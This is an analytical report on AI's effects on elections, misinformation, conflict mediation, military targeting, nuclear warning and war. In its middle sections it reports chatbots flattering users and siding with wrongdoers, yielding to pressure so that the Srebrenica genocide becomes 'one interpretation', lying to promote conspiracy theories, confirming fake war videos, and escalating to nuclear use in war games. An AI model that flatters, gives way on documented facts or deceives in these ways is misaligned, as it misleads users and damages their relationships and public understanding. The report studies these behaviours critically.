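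Spending to promote AI-generated political ads reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That is still less than 2% of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact projected for all political advertising in the two-year election cycle.

The advertisements don't seem to have worked well. Republican-aligned groups paid for most of them, and the Republicans did badly. Talarico, one of the most heavily deepfaked candidates in the country, won. The election result is weak evidence either way, since the president's party usually loses ground in midterms and might have lost more without the advertisements. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists still expect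 to experiment further.

Foreign governments have had mixed success with AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two networks that used its chatbot, ChatGPT. The Russian one ran a fake research organization in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The organization's local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and they, rather than ChatGPT, wrote much of what it published, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), to write reports to their bosses about how well the work was going.

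*OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Iranian network invented seven Western journalists and published nearly 100 articles under their names. The network became busier after the war between the United States and Iran began in 2026. OpenAI concluded that stories planted in established news outlets had reached more people than fake social media accounts had. So although AI made the work cheaper, both networks still relied on the old trick of borrowing the credibility of real editors and researchers to reach an audience.

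Fake videos can reach a huge audience during a war. When Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025, supporters of both sides circulated AI-generated videos of missile strikes and wrecked aircraft. The BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, found that the three most popular fakes had more than 100 million views in total. Some users of X asked Grok whether the videos were genuine, and in some cases it answered firmly that they were. View counts don't show how many people believed the videos, and nobody has measured how many viewers became more hostile because of them.

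Fakes may also do harm by making people doubt what is real. In a March 2026 Marist University poll cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. Travis Ridout, who helps run the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to stop believing anything. Politicians can exploit this doubt. In experiments that Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues published in 2024, politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation won back some support if voters had only read about the scandal, but not if they had seen it on video. The researchers ran those experiments before convincing AI video was common, so video may now protect the public less well against such false denials.

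### Is demand still the limit?

In 2023 the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown, mainly because its spread had never been limited by a shortage of false stories. Anyone who wanted misinformation could already find more than they could read, and most people did not want it and saw very little. They also argued that better fakes would not change much, because an old photograph with a false caption already works, and that personalized messages would have small effects, because campaigns must still get people's attention.

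Three years later, much of this has held up. The supply of AI-made political advertising grew enormously without any visible effect on the elections. The Iranian network's fake social media accounts reached few people. In Velez's experiment, a persuasive chatbot was available every day, but its users mostly wanted to talk about other things. Argyle et al. found little extra benefit from tailoring a message to the individual. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, searched for signs that superhuman persuasion in experiments had led to superhuman persuasion elsewhere, and found none. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots can persuade but expects that turning that ability into influence will be hard.

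The argument is weaker in a war or a disaster, when millions of people want footage sooner than journalists can supply it, so the supply of fakes matters more. It is also weaker for ordinary questions to chatbots, because the hundreds of millions of people who use them every week may get misinformation without seeking it. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries check AI assistants' answers about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often poor sourcing, and major inaccuracies in 20%.

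Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warned in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, that one operator could run thousands of AI personas, each with its own memory and a consistent identity. The personas could join online communities, test which messages worked and coordinate without repeating one another's words. Platforms usually catch fake accounts by looking for that repetition. The operator's aim would be to make it look as if many independent people already held a view.

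If swarms worked, they would weaken the argument about demand, because people partly decide what to want and say by watching others. They would change what people thought was normal, as Paluck's radio drama in Rwanda did, but without its good intentions. Schroeder and colleagues described a danger but did not measure a working swarm, and what OpenAI found in October was much cruder.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

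The best-known evidence that AI can restore agreement on facts comes from Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. In 2024 they asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A chatbot then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. About a quarter of the believers were no longer convinced. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and found one misleading and none false.

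The result was surprising because many psychologists thought conspiracy theories met emotional needs that facts could not address. It has also been replicated. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which AI dialogues reduced such beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than that of their own open conversation about a basic income. In a 2025 experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues, the method worked even when people thought they were talking to a human, so the effect seems to come mostly from the arguments themselves.

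But chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a chatbot argue for or against it. When allowed to lie, the chatbots could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy found the chatbot more informative and came away trusting AI more.

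Other results from those experiments are more encouraging. Telling the chatbot to make only accurate claims greatly reduced how much it misled people, and a later correction reversed the effect. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. Debunking also improved the practice social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while promoting a conspiracy theory barely worsened them. The benefits of debunking may therefore spread to other people more readily than the harm from promoting conspiracy theories.

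These trials measure what happens when a believer discusses the theory with a chatbot, so Velez's finding about rare conversations applies to them too. If opportunities for covert persuasion are rare in ordinary use, so are opportunities for a chatbot to correct a false belief. People who believe a conspiracy theory may be especially unlikely to ask for a rebuttal.

### Flattery and private quarrels

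Chatbots can affect how people get along even in conversations that don't mention politics. Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the chatbots learn to flatter. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it can affect any conversation in which someone asks for advice.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues studied how AI sycophancy affects quarrels. They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on posts from an online forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, choosing cases in which the strangers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases.

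They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

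The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how many apologies were never made. Friends flatter people too, so an angry person without a chatbot might have found a human ally instead. Even so, this is among the more worrying results about AI and harmony, because it involves a common use of chatbots and affects people's willingness to settle differences, which harmony requires. Users also enjoy the flattery, so a company that makes its chatbot more critical may lose customers to competitors.

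### An AI mediator

Chatbots can also help people settle differences if they are designed to do so. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain and published the results in *Science* in 2024.

Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements the group might agree on, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those rankings in a simulated vote and showed the group the winning statement. Members then wrote criticisms, and the system revised the statement in response.

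Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and found them clearer and less biased. Participants' opinions also moved closer together. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's objections as well as the majority view. But 56% is a modest lead, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The system also could not check facts or keep a discussion civil, which are large parts of a mediator's work.

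Other researchers have since taken similar methods outside the laboratory. Between April and July 2024, Andrew Konya and colleagues used language models and a series of online dialogues to help about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders write joint statements. At least 84% of participants on each side agreed with every statement in the final set. This agreement is remarkable so soon after the October 2023 attacks and during the war in Gaza. But the participants already worked for peace, so the result doesn't show that the method would work with their opponents.

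AI can also help without writing anything for the group. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired Americans who disagreed about gun control and had an AI suggest more considerate wording for one partner's messages before they were sent. The conversations went better and the partners showed each other more respect, though neither changed their mind about guns. That is a success on Li's reading of Confucian harmony, which allows disagreement but not contempt. The experiment that reduced hostility on X also used a language model to find the hostile posts.

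### When balance is the wrong answer

Giving each side a hearing, as mediators usually try to do, can be a mistake when the subject is a massacre that one side denies. Kryshtal (2026), in *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, tested how chatbots handle such subjects. The test used conflict sensitivity, a standard from humanitarian work for judging whether an action strengthens the divisions between groups or weakens their connections. Aid agencies adopted this standard after finding that well-meant help had often made conflicts worse.

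The test covered nine configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Each had 90 conversations about conflicts, including those in Ukraine, Myanmar and South Sudan. Some users claimed to be journalists or aid workers, and some used ethnic slurs, including *inyenzi*, or "cockroach", which RTLM used for Tutsi. Others pressed the chatbot for a "balanced" account of a documented atrocity. Another AI model scored every answer from 1 to 10, and Kryshtal counted scores of 7 or more as failures. For example, an answer that presented genocide denial as a valid position in a debate would fail.

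Failure rates ranged from 6% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for Grok 4. Pressure for balance did the most damage, as results for four of the configurations show.

| Model | Failures in all conversations | Failures without added pressure | Failures when pressed for balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with extended thinking | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 20% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 13% | 100% |
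| Grok 4 | 47% | 20% | 87% |

In one conversation, a user asked Grok 4 to remove the word "genocide" from the opening of a summary about Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys in 1995. International courts have ruled that the massacre was genocide, but Grok agreed to the change and rewrote the ruling as one interpretation among several. Kryshtal suspects sycophancy is partly to blame, since the models gave in when users pushed.

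The percentages look more precise than they are. The 90 conversations came from 15 scenarios in six versions, so each figure in the last two columns appears to rest on only 15 conversations. GPT-4o-mini went from failing two to failing all 15, which is too large a change to be due to chance, but the difference between 87% and 100% is only two conversations. Claude Sonnet 4, which scored the answers, was also one of the models tested, although two peacebuilding practitioners helped to calibrate the scoring. The conversations were invented and all in English. They show what chatbots would write, but nobody checked whether the answers did any harm in a real conflict.

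Answers about Israel and the Palestinians and about Russia and Ukraine, the conflicts with the most news coverage, scored worst on average, while those about Rwanda were among the best. One explanation is that courts and historians have had thirty years to establish what happened in Rwanda, whereas models learn about current wars from rival accounts. If so, chatbots will be least reliable about a conflict while people are still fighting it. But the results also show that better design helps, since OpenAI's older small model failed 40% of the time and its newer one failed 6%.

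### Can anyone trace a rise in division to AI?

So far, no one has traced a measured rise in any country's division to AI. Experiments show that AI can change opinions and behaviour in particular conversations, but not that it has changed a society. Broad surveys show no sudden change either, and Americans' trust in one another was no lower in 2024 than before chatbots arrived.

That absence of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because national surveys would miss a fairly large effect. Before chatbots arrived, the gap between Americans' ratings of their own party and the other party was growing by about 0.9 points a year. If AI had made the gap grow 10% faster, it would have added about 0.4 points over four years. A survey of 1,000 partisans could not detect so small a change, because its margin of error is roughly 1.7 points. If AI had doubled the rate, the extra 3.7 points would be large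 enough to detect, but only if we were sure that the old trend would otherwise have continued. For the same reasons, AI could have made Americans slightly less hostile without any survey showing it.

The methods that worked for radio and Facebook are hard to use on chatbots, because chatbots spread almost everywhere at once and terrain doesn't block access to them. The closest thing to a natural experiment came in Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023 in response to an order from the country's privacy regulator. Economists used the block to study programmers' output, but it was probably too short and too early to reveal much about how Italians felt about one another.

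## Does AI make war more likely or more deadly?

AI's influence is easier to find in war than in opinion surveys, because armies announce that they use AI and investigators can examine a single strike. AI could make wars deadlier by speeding up target selection and making weapons cheaper. It could make war more likely by producing false intelligence, or by leaving leaders less time to think after a warning of nuclear attack. But armies bombed the wrong buildings and acted on false reports long before they had AI, so some of the harm would have happened anyway.

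### A thousand targets in a day

The American military's best-known AI system is the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the data company Palantir. Livingstone (2026) writes in Air Force Times that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons to use against them. Anthropic's language model Claude runs inside Maven, where it ranks the targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

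AI doesn't account for all of that speed. At the start of the air campaign against Iraq in March 2003, General Richard Myers said that American forces would hit several hundred targets in the coming hours, and they did not have Maven. AI's clearest effect has been to reduce the number of people the work takes. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people in an American army unit using Maven could do the targeting work that had taken roughly 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The unit's goal was to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

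Some Israeli officers have described even shorter checks in Gaza. Six intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham, in an account published by *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army used the list although it knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said that commanders had accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

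If the officers' account is right, commanders, not software, decided how many bystanders they were willing to kill. But under the same rule, the army would probably have killed fewer people if it had had fewer names to target. AI matters most when an army has more bombs than targets, and much less when bombs are scarce. Even with AI-assisted targeting in Iran, the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, was reportedly telling the White House by July that the target list was mostly exhausted.

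Faster targeting can also cancel out an improvement in accuracy, as a case with invented numbers shows.

| | Strikes | Share on the wrong target | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| With AI, same number of strikes | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| With AI, three times as many strikes | 3,000 | 1% | 30 |

If AI halves the error rate but the army uses the saved time to strike more than twice as often, it hits more wrong targets than before. A faster campaign might still save lives if it ended the war sooner. That has not happened in the Iran war, where Iran was still attacking American forces almost nine months after the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. American leaders made similar mistakes in Vietnam without AI, so it is hard to say whether Maven made today's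 leaders more confident about attacking Iran. No published evidence shows that Maven influenced the decision to go to war.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026) gives the Iranian authorities' early figure of 168 dead. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the local prosecutor put the toll at 156 and that United Nations investigators counted 157, including 123 children. The true number is probably close to the last two figures, which nearly agree.

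The building had once been part of a compound belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the naval base next door by 2016, and the school later had its own website. An American intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, this made no difference because the analyst's note was in a software tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Staff reviewed the building several times, using images that were reportedly seven years old, but nobody corrected the entry.

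A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) says the mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray, and concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building. That doesn't mean they knew it was a school. The mission named the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack, and Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports the mission's finding that American forces had acted recklessly.

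In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked whether AI had helped to identify the school as a target. Cooper acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November, and the public still has no official answer about AI's role.

The school might have been hit even without AI. The false entry was in the database before the war, and anyone planning strikes from it would have seen a naval facility near the Strait of Hormuz. Former military officials blamed people and outdated records, not AI. The US made a very similar mistake without AI in May 1999, when its bombers destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had the wrong location for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake still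 listed the embassy at its old address.

AI may have mattered more after the building was on the target list. American doctrine includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting, and it is unclear whether anyone did this for the school. A staff preparing 1,000 targets has a fifth as much time for each as one preparing 200. The reports O'Connor summarises blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. But people had also weakened the checks. In the month of the strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's civilian protection centre by about 90%, and the regional command's civilian casualty team went from ten people to one.

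The children might also have lived if the military had used AI differently. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with public maps and send anything odd to a person for review. A school with a website would have been easy to flag. AI most likely raised an already serious risk to the school by increasing the pace, but nobody outside the inquiry has enough information to say by how much.

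The United States has also killed more civilians in a single mistake without AI. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that it was descending towards them.

### Ukraine's drones mostly have pilots

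Drones have made killing much cheaper, and they don't need AI. Dodwell (2026), in *How AI is changing the nature of war and conflict*, describes a warning in the latest Global Peace Index that AI is "lowering the marginal cost of lethality", but much of that fall in cost has come from the drones. In Ukraine, the typical attack drone costs several hundred dollars, and a soldier wearing video goggles steers it into its target. Ukrainian officials have estimated that drones cause 70% to 80% of casualties at the front.

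AI helps drones mainly in the last few hundred metres of flight. As a drone nears its target, it often loses its radio link because of jamming or terrain. With automatic guidance, the pilot selects a target on the screen while the link still works, and software keeps the drone on course if the signal fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about 1.3 drones per hit instead of almost seven.

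That fivefold gain would be the added effect of AI only if the alternative were an ordinary radio-controlled drone. Both armies also control drones through many kilometres of thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block. The cable is heavy and can snag, but these drones need no AI. If AI guidance disappeared, armies would use more cable and lose more drones, but they would still rely on drones.

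Choosing a target automatically is harder than following one that a person has chosen. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because soldiers camouflage them. His company leaves the final command to an operator, as does every other Ukrainian drone maker the outlet interviewed. But Matviyuk wants to use operators less and less. If one person could direct fifty drones, the supply of trained pilots would no longer limit the number of attacks, and AI could change the death toll far more than it has so far.

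Unmanned weapons could make war either more or less likely to start. Leaders may take more risks when no pilot can die or be captured, but they may also feel less need to retaliate when they lose a machine. In war games that the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran with military officers, players responded less aggressively to the loss of a drone than to the loss of an aircraft with a crew. Similarly, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought it disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He said the strike might have killed 150 people. People were flying that drone remotely, but the same reasoning would apply if AI had flown it.

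### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the American military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed the episode for CNN in September. According to the Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. An analyst at a special operations command then found that the report had come from an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

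Accounts of the analyst's role differ. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) describes an analyst who asked the chatbot to examine the ship's manifest. In The Jerusalem Post's account, an analyst both used the chatbot and discovered the problem, so the same person may have made the mistake and caught it. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

AI played a more direct part here than it seems to have played in Minab. Without the chatbot, a person would have had to read the manifest, and would probably not have seen nuclear parts that weren't there. But people circulated the claim and prepared an armed boarding before anyone had checked it.

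People have made much the same mistake without AI. In 1993 American intelligence claimed that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. China angrily demanded an apology, but there was no fighting. The claim by one of CNN's sources that the 2026 report "almost started a war" may therefore be an exaggeration, although boarding a ship by force is more dangerous than following it. The most destructive false intelligence of recent decades also came from people. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States relied partly on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories.

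AI increases the number of claims that someone has to check. Suppose that one ship in 10,000 carries weapons parts, and that a chatbot reads all 10,000 manifests. It finds the guilty ship and wrongly accuses only one in every thousand of the others. That still produces about ten false alarms for one real discovery. An analyst who could read only 100 manifests a month would produce far fewer alarms of either kind. The extra false alarms do little harm if someone checks each one before any aircraft take off, but a great deal if readers of the report don't know that a chatbot wrote it.

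### Nuclear false alarms before AI

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live American missile warning system, and screens at the warning centre in Colorado falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighter planes took off, as did the aircraft meant to carry the president during a nuclear war, although the president was not aboard. After about six minutes, officers established that satellites and radars had detected no missiles. The following June, a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar caused two more false alarms.

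On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a malfunction because he thought nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles, the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

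AI could plausibly have made any of these incidents less likely. A good image-recognition system might have identified the sunlight, and software that checks for inconsistencies might have detected that the 1979 data matched an exercise. Yet designers would have to train such systems on simulations, because no one has ever recorded a real nuclear attack. Petrov was suspicious because what he saw did not fit his idea of how a war would begin. It is hard to test whether an AI system would flag a warning as doubtful for the right reasons in a situation its designers never imagined.

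The way armies connect such a system may matter as much as its accuracy. In 1979 and 1983 officers could compare one source of evidence with another. Suppose that satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will give one on the same day only once in a million days. If a single AI program interprets both, and on one day in 100,000 makes an error that affects both readings, false alarms that appear to have two independent sources become about eleven times as common, even though the program errs a hundred times less often than either sensor.

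The other difficulty is that a president might have only a few minutes to decide, because a missile launched from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that. AI that analysed a warning in ten seconds instead of three minutes would give the president more time to think. But commanders could also use the time saved to launch sooner, particularly if they believed the other side was doing the same. AI might add to this pressure by making it easier to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, because a government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement does not cover the systems that warn of an attack.

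### Language models in war games

To find out how AI might behave in a crisis, researchers have let language models play war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had a model play eight imaginary countries at once. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios, one starting with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no crisis. They ran ten games for each combination of model and scenario, or 150 in total.

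Rivera and colleagues scored every action by how much it escalated the conflict, giving −2 to peaceful gestures, 4 to posturing, and 60 to nuclear actions. All five models tended to escalate, even in the games that began peacefully, and they often built up their arms, but they rarely used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a chatbot helpful and cautious. Its stated reason for one nuclear strike was, in effect, that it had the weapons and might as well use them. The scores depend on the weights the researchers chose, but the nuclear strikes occurred regardless of those weights.

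Those models are now far out of date, but newer ones have not been more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 20 of them, at least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear attacks on the enemy's cities were rare. The rules let a model surrender or give the other side what it wanted, but none did, even when losing badly.

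GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end, but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. So a model that seems cautious when tested without a deadline could give very different advice when a real warning leaves only a few minutes to decide.

Critics object that nothing is at stake in these games, and that a language model may just be continuing the kind of story it was given. The designers also start with two hostile powers and offer nuclear weapons as an option, so an exciting story is likely to include them. These are good reasons not to read 95% as the chance that AI would start a nuclear war, and nobody has proposed giving a chatbot the authority to launch missiles.

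Human players of war games tend to behave differently from language models, even though they aren't risking their lives either. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of American war games from the Cold War and found in 2018 that the officials and officers playing them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when the game seemed to encourage it. The players had careers and consciences to consider, and a model has no obvious equivalent. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models directly with 214 national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many choices but could be more aggressive. When the researchers asked the models to simulate a discussion among advisers, the advisers agreed with one another far too easily, which the researchers called "farcical harmony".

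The more realistic danger is probably that officials under pressure may ask an AI system what to do and treat a confident answer as the considered view of many experts. None of these experiments measured what real leaders would do with such advice, and leaders have also escalated crises on bad advice from people.

### Can AI save lives in war?

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven, the U.S. military's AI system, has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Supporters of military AI argue that better information lets armies kill fewer civilians. Their argument has some logic, since many civilians die because someone mistook them for fighters. But in one of Shabibi's cases, the information from Maven led to an attack on men who may have been civilians. In October 2019, American special forces raided the hideout of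 the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the commander ordered an attack. Two men were killed and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, and the military rejected his claim.

In that case better detection made things worse, because the system found a vehicle without identifying who was in it. But a rise in civilian deaths after Maven was introduced would not by itself prove that AI caused the increase, since deaths also rise when an army bombs more often or fights in cities.

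The few published measurements of accuracy aren't encouraging, but they are old. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. In 2021 an experimental Air Force system was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. AI has improved enormously since then, and nobody outside the military knows the current figures.

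Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, thinks that checking the result matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which copies existing procedures will make the same errors faster. Tools that look for signs of civilians are possible, but militaries rarely ask for them.

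Some of the best evidence that software can save lives in war comes from systems that warn civilians of air strikes. During the Syrian civil war, the company Hala Systems built a warning network called Sentry. Volunteers reported aircraft taking off, and software combined their reports with sensor data to predict where the planes were heading. People in the likely target area received a warning several minutes before the bombs fell, which is enough time to reach a cellar. Hala estimated that this reduced casualties by 20% to 30% in heavily bombed areas. This is the company's own estimate, and nobody could run a controlled trial under bombardment to test it.

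Predicting wars months ahead is hard. VIEWS, a system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, uses machine learning to forecast deaths in conflict up to three years in advance. Such systems are good at predicting that violent places will stay violent, which is often obvious. Samuel Bazzi and colleagues tested this in 2022 with detailed local data from Colombia and Indonesia. Their models reliably found places with persistent violence but did poorly at predicting new outbreaks, the kind governments would most like to prevent.

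Even an accurate warning is useful only if someone acts on it. The UN Security Council demanded an end to the siege of El Fasher in June 2024, sixteen months before the massacre there, so a better forecast would not have saved the city. Monitoring a ceasefire has the same limitation. AI can compare satellite images and flag new trenches or burned houses much faster than people can, but monitors may have no power to enforce an agreement even when they know exactly who broke it. International monitors in eastern Ukraine recorded about 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017 alone, mostly by ear and with cameras, and the fighting continued.

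AI may help more in the negotiations themselves. Williams (2026), in *How AI Is Changing War and Peace*, lists scenario planning and public consultation among AI's uses for peacemakers, though she gives no measured results. The UN mission in Libya tried public consultation in 2020, holding online dialogues in which about 1,000 Libyans answered questions and rated one another's answers. Software grouped the responses as they arrived, so negotiators could learn what ordinary people wanted without relying entirely on the armed groups at the table. Libya's warring sides signed a ceasefire that October, and large-scale fighting between them has not resumed. But a military stalemate and pressure from foreign governments had already pushed them towards an agreement, and no one has measured whether the software made any difference.

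## Is competition over AI creating new conflicts?

People can fight over AI as well as use it to fight. Governments compete for the chips that train it, townspeople object to the data centres that run it, and workers fear that it will take their jobs. If AI disappeared, some of these disputes would end, which suggests that AI created them. Others are old rivalries that would soon continue over something else.

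### How a future advantage can start a war today

War is hard to explain if leaders are rational, because fighting destroys part of what they are fighting for. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two states don't avoid war by agreeing to the division it would probably produce.

Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 100, such as influence over a region. The winner of a war takes everything, each side has a 50% chance of winning, and each side loses 10 from the fighting itself. Each can expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from a war, so any deal that gives both sides more than 40 is better than fighting.

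Now suppose that A is about to build much better AI, which will cut B's chance of winning from 50% to 20%.

| | Before A has better AI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| B's chance of winning a war | 50% | 20% |
| What B expects from a war | 40 | 10 |
| What A expects from a war | 40 | 70 |
| What B can get from a peaceful deal | 40 to 60 | 10 to 30 |

Once A can expect 70 from a war, it will leave B no more than 30. B gets 40 by fighting now and at most 30 by waiting, so it attacks, even though A has not threatened it. A would rather promise B a permanent share of 45, which would leave both better off than a war, but B has no reason to believe a promise that A could break once it was stronger. Fearon called this a commitment problem and distinguished it from wars that begin because states misjudge each other's strength or resolve, which is easy to do when both have reasons to bluff.

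The example depends on several assumptions. B has to see the change coming and know roughly how large it will be. B's loss from the change, 30 here, must also exceed the combined cost of a war, which is 20. If B's chance of winning were going to fall only to 40%, B could get up to 50 by waiting and might keep the peace. A must also be unable to compensate B in advance. If A gave B something else worth 15 that A could never take back, B could end up with as much as 45 without a war. The result also changes if nuclear weapons raise the cost of war to 60 for each side, because B would then expect −10 from fighting, which is worse than giving up everything.

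The most doubtful assumption behind a preventive war over AI is that it would permanently stop a rival from growing stronger. Bombs can destroy data centres and chips, but people would still know how to train a model. If the rival rebuilt within a few years, the attacker would have fought a war and would still face a stronger rival. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein responded with a larger, secret programme.

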